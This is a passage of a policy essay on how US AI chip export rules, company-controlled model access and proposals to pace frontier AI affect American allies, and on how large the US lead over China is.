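On January 13, 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, his administration announced a rule that sorted countries into three tiers for buying advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners could buy them with few limits. Roughly 120 countries faced caps, usually about 50,000 chips each through 2027. A country could double its cap by signing an agreement with Washington. The last tier, which included China and Russia, could buy almost none.

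Only 12 of the 31 other NATO members were in the top tier. Poland, Portugal, Greece and the Baltic states were in the middle tier, alongside countries the United States had never promised to defend. The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all in the top tier. Biden's officials wanted to stop chips from reaching China through third countries, but Portugal seems an unlikely major smuggling route. The tiers matched an ally's value to the AI industry better than they matched its treaty with the United States, which fits the threat explanation better than the institutional one.

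Washington also set the tiers by itself. The European Commission and the Polish government objected, but they had no vote and no panel to appeal to.

In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule. It objected, among other things, that the rule offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The administration turned to deals with individual governments, starting with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and in July it created a programme to sell packages of American chips, models and software abroad. In its AI plan that month, it also called for tariffs and wider export controls if allies sold China what American companies could not.

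Dropping the tiers removed a limit on Poland and Portugal but left them without a general rule to rely on. A deal with Washington can be less secure than a rule. Britain signed a technology agreement covering AI with the United States in September 2025, but in December Washington suspended work on it during a dispute over food standards and a British tax on digital companies. That month the United States also launched Pax Silica, a group of governments that promised to cooperate on AI supply chains. Japan, South Korea and Britain joined. The group resembles Amodei's coalition, but its founding declaration is not binding.

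In June 2026 Amodei criticised the treatment of AI as a tool of trade policy. He wanted Congress to pass the MATCH Act, a bill to align allied controls on chip-making equipment with American ones. As introduced, the bill would give allies a deadline and then apply American controls to companies from countries that missed it. Amodei describes a coalition of sovereign equals, yet the bill would pressure its members to comply. Rivalry with China is again a reason both to share with allies and to coerce them.

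Access to the most capable AI models works differently, because companies have so far made most of the decisions. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, from the general public and gave it to a limited group of organisations so they could find and fix software weaknesses. The launch partners it named were American, though Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body, also tested the model. An ally without such an institute had to ask a foreign company for help with its own defences, and no treaty entitled it to an answer. Washington has already claimed the power to decide who gets access, because the January 2025 rule also restricted the export of the most advanced models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model.

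### Limits a leader could accept

Most of the recent proposals for limiting a leader in AI apply to companies. Amodei wants outside evaluators to work inside each leading company with access like an employee's, as bank supervisors sometimes do, and Anthropic has committed to this. The second step of his plan is for companies in democracies to agree on common standards and limits on the pace of progress. The last step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as each side can verify compliance.

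His sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), proposes principles for American legislation. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), one would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build its successor. Anthropic already waits 14 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that the proposals would also let regulators block the training or use of models that pose an unacceptable risk.

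A waiting period could help allies indirectly. The runaway advantage depends on AI quickly building better AI, so a delay in each round would give other countries more time to catch up or make agreements. But the American government would control the delay and could end it.

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, makes a related objection in Freedom Bunker's report. He says Amodei has written at length about aligning AI but nothing about aligning the officials who would hold the off switch. This overlooks Amodei's other essays, which propose several checks on governments. From an ally's point of view, though, it is a reasonable objection to the legislation, because a regulator that answers only to Washington makes American companies safer but leaves the US government no more predictable.

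Fist and colleagues make a proposal that could be more useful to allies. They want governments to speed up work on technology for verifying AI agreements between parties that distrust each other. They are mainly concerned with China, but an ally could use the same tools to check whether the United States was keeping a promise, such as one to reserve part of a data centre's capacity for allied governments.

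Verification would let allies detect a broken promise, but they would also need a way to retaliate, as the European Union had in the steel dispute of 2002 and 2003. In AI, their best leverage is probably the supply chain. A treaty could tie the supply of Dutch and Japanese chipmaking equipment to guaranteed access to American models. If the United States cut off that access, it would risk losing spare parts and maintenance for its chip factories. This would avoid part of Schweller's dilemma about binding a strong state, because the allies would be responsible for enforcement.

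The allies would have to make this bargain early. In Ikenberry's account, the victor offers it after the war, when the victor is strongest. But if AI makes allied suppliers less necessary, the allies will have the most leverage before anyone has a decisive lead. Few of them seem ready to use that leverage while they also depend on the United States for protection.

### How large the lead is now

Freedom Bunker reports that Amodei, in his essay of November 30, 2026, wrote that American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. This is one executive's estimate, and he has reasons both to understate the lead and to overstate it. A small lead strengthens his case for tighter chip controls, while a large one makes a slowdown look safer.

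In June Amodei wrote that a country three years behind in AI could be like medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. He now puts the American lead at one year at most, so by his own figures the United States does not yet have the kind of advantage that the second premise describes.

The lead in chips is larger than the lead in models. In January 2026 Amodei judged that China was several years behind in producing the most advanced chips in quantity. That lag could widen the gap in models if export controls hold. Alberto thinks China is already too far behind for a slowdown to threaten the West's position.

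*The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) asks what a lead in AI would consist of, and how a slightly better model would become military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. This is a good question to ask of the second premise, since China has nuclear weapons and its economy is much larger relative to America's than the Soviet economy ever was. Amodei worries that powerful AI might defeat a nuclear deterrent, but says only that he is not sure the deterrent would hold.

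Bauschard also asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage. China might try to stop the United States before the advantage became decisive. The last years before the United States had no rival could then be very tense, and its allies would be either unusually valuable or unusually frightened.

No state yet appears close to leading in AI without a rival, therefore. That could change quickly if AI starts to speed up its own development. If the pace of American progress tripled and China's did not, a 12-month lead would soon represent as much progress as three years did before.

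### Where the analogy with 1991 fails

The United States took decades to build the position it held after 1991, and the effects on its allies appeared slowly. Its alliances and trade rules had time to become hard to leave before the Soviet Union collapsed. In January 2026 Amodei thought AI might be only one or two years from building its successors without human help. A state that took the lead that quickly would belong to few AI institutions that were hard to leave. It would still be in NATO and the IMF, but neither has rules about who gets access to AI.

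The leaders in AI are also companies rather than states. Alberto thinks two of them, Anthropic and OpenAI, dominate progress. A company needs foreign customers, which gives it a reason to treat other countries fairly well, but it can't sign a treaty, and its own government can overrule it. Amodei compares the danger to the East India Company, which took on many of the powers of a state. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the industry should police itself at all, and notes that Amodei's company was winning the race when he proposed slowing it. An ally may have to worry about both a company that can change its terms of service and a government that can seize control of the company, but the history of American restraint covers only the government.

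The lead might also never shrink. In Ikenberry's account, a victor invests in rules mainly because it expects to decline. A runaway advantage would remove that expectation, and with it most of the value of *L*. This difference makes the AI case look worse for allies than the 1990s did.

So far, leads in AI have been short. Amodei says the top American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Rivals can steal a model's weights or train their own systems on its answers, and he wants stronger protection against both. Krauthammer was confident in 2002 that American dominance would last, but about twenty years later China was nearly a peer. A state that leads in AI could make the same mistake, and it would treat its allies according to how long it expected its lead to last.
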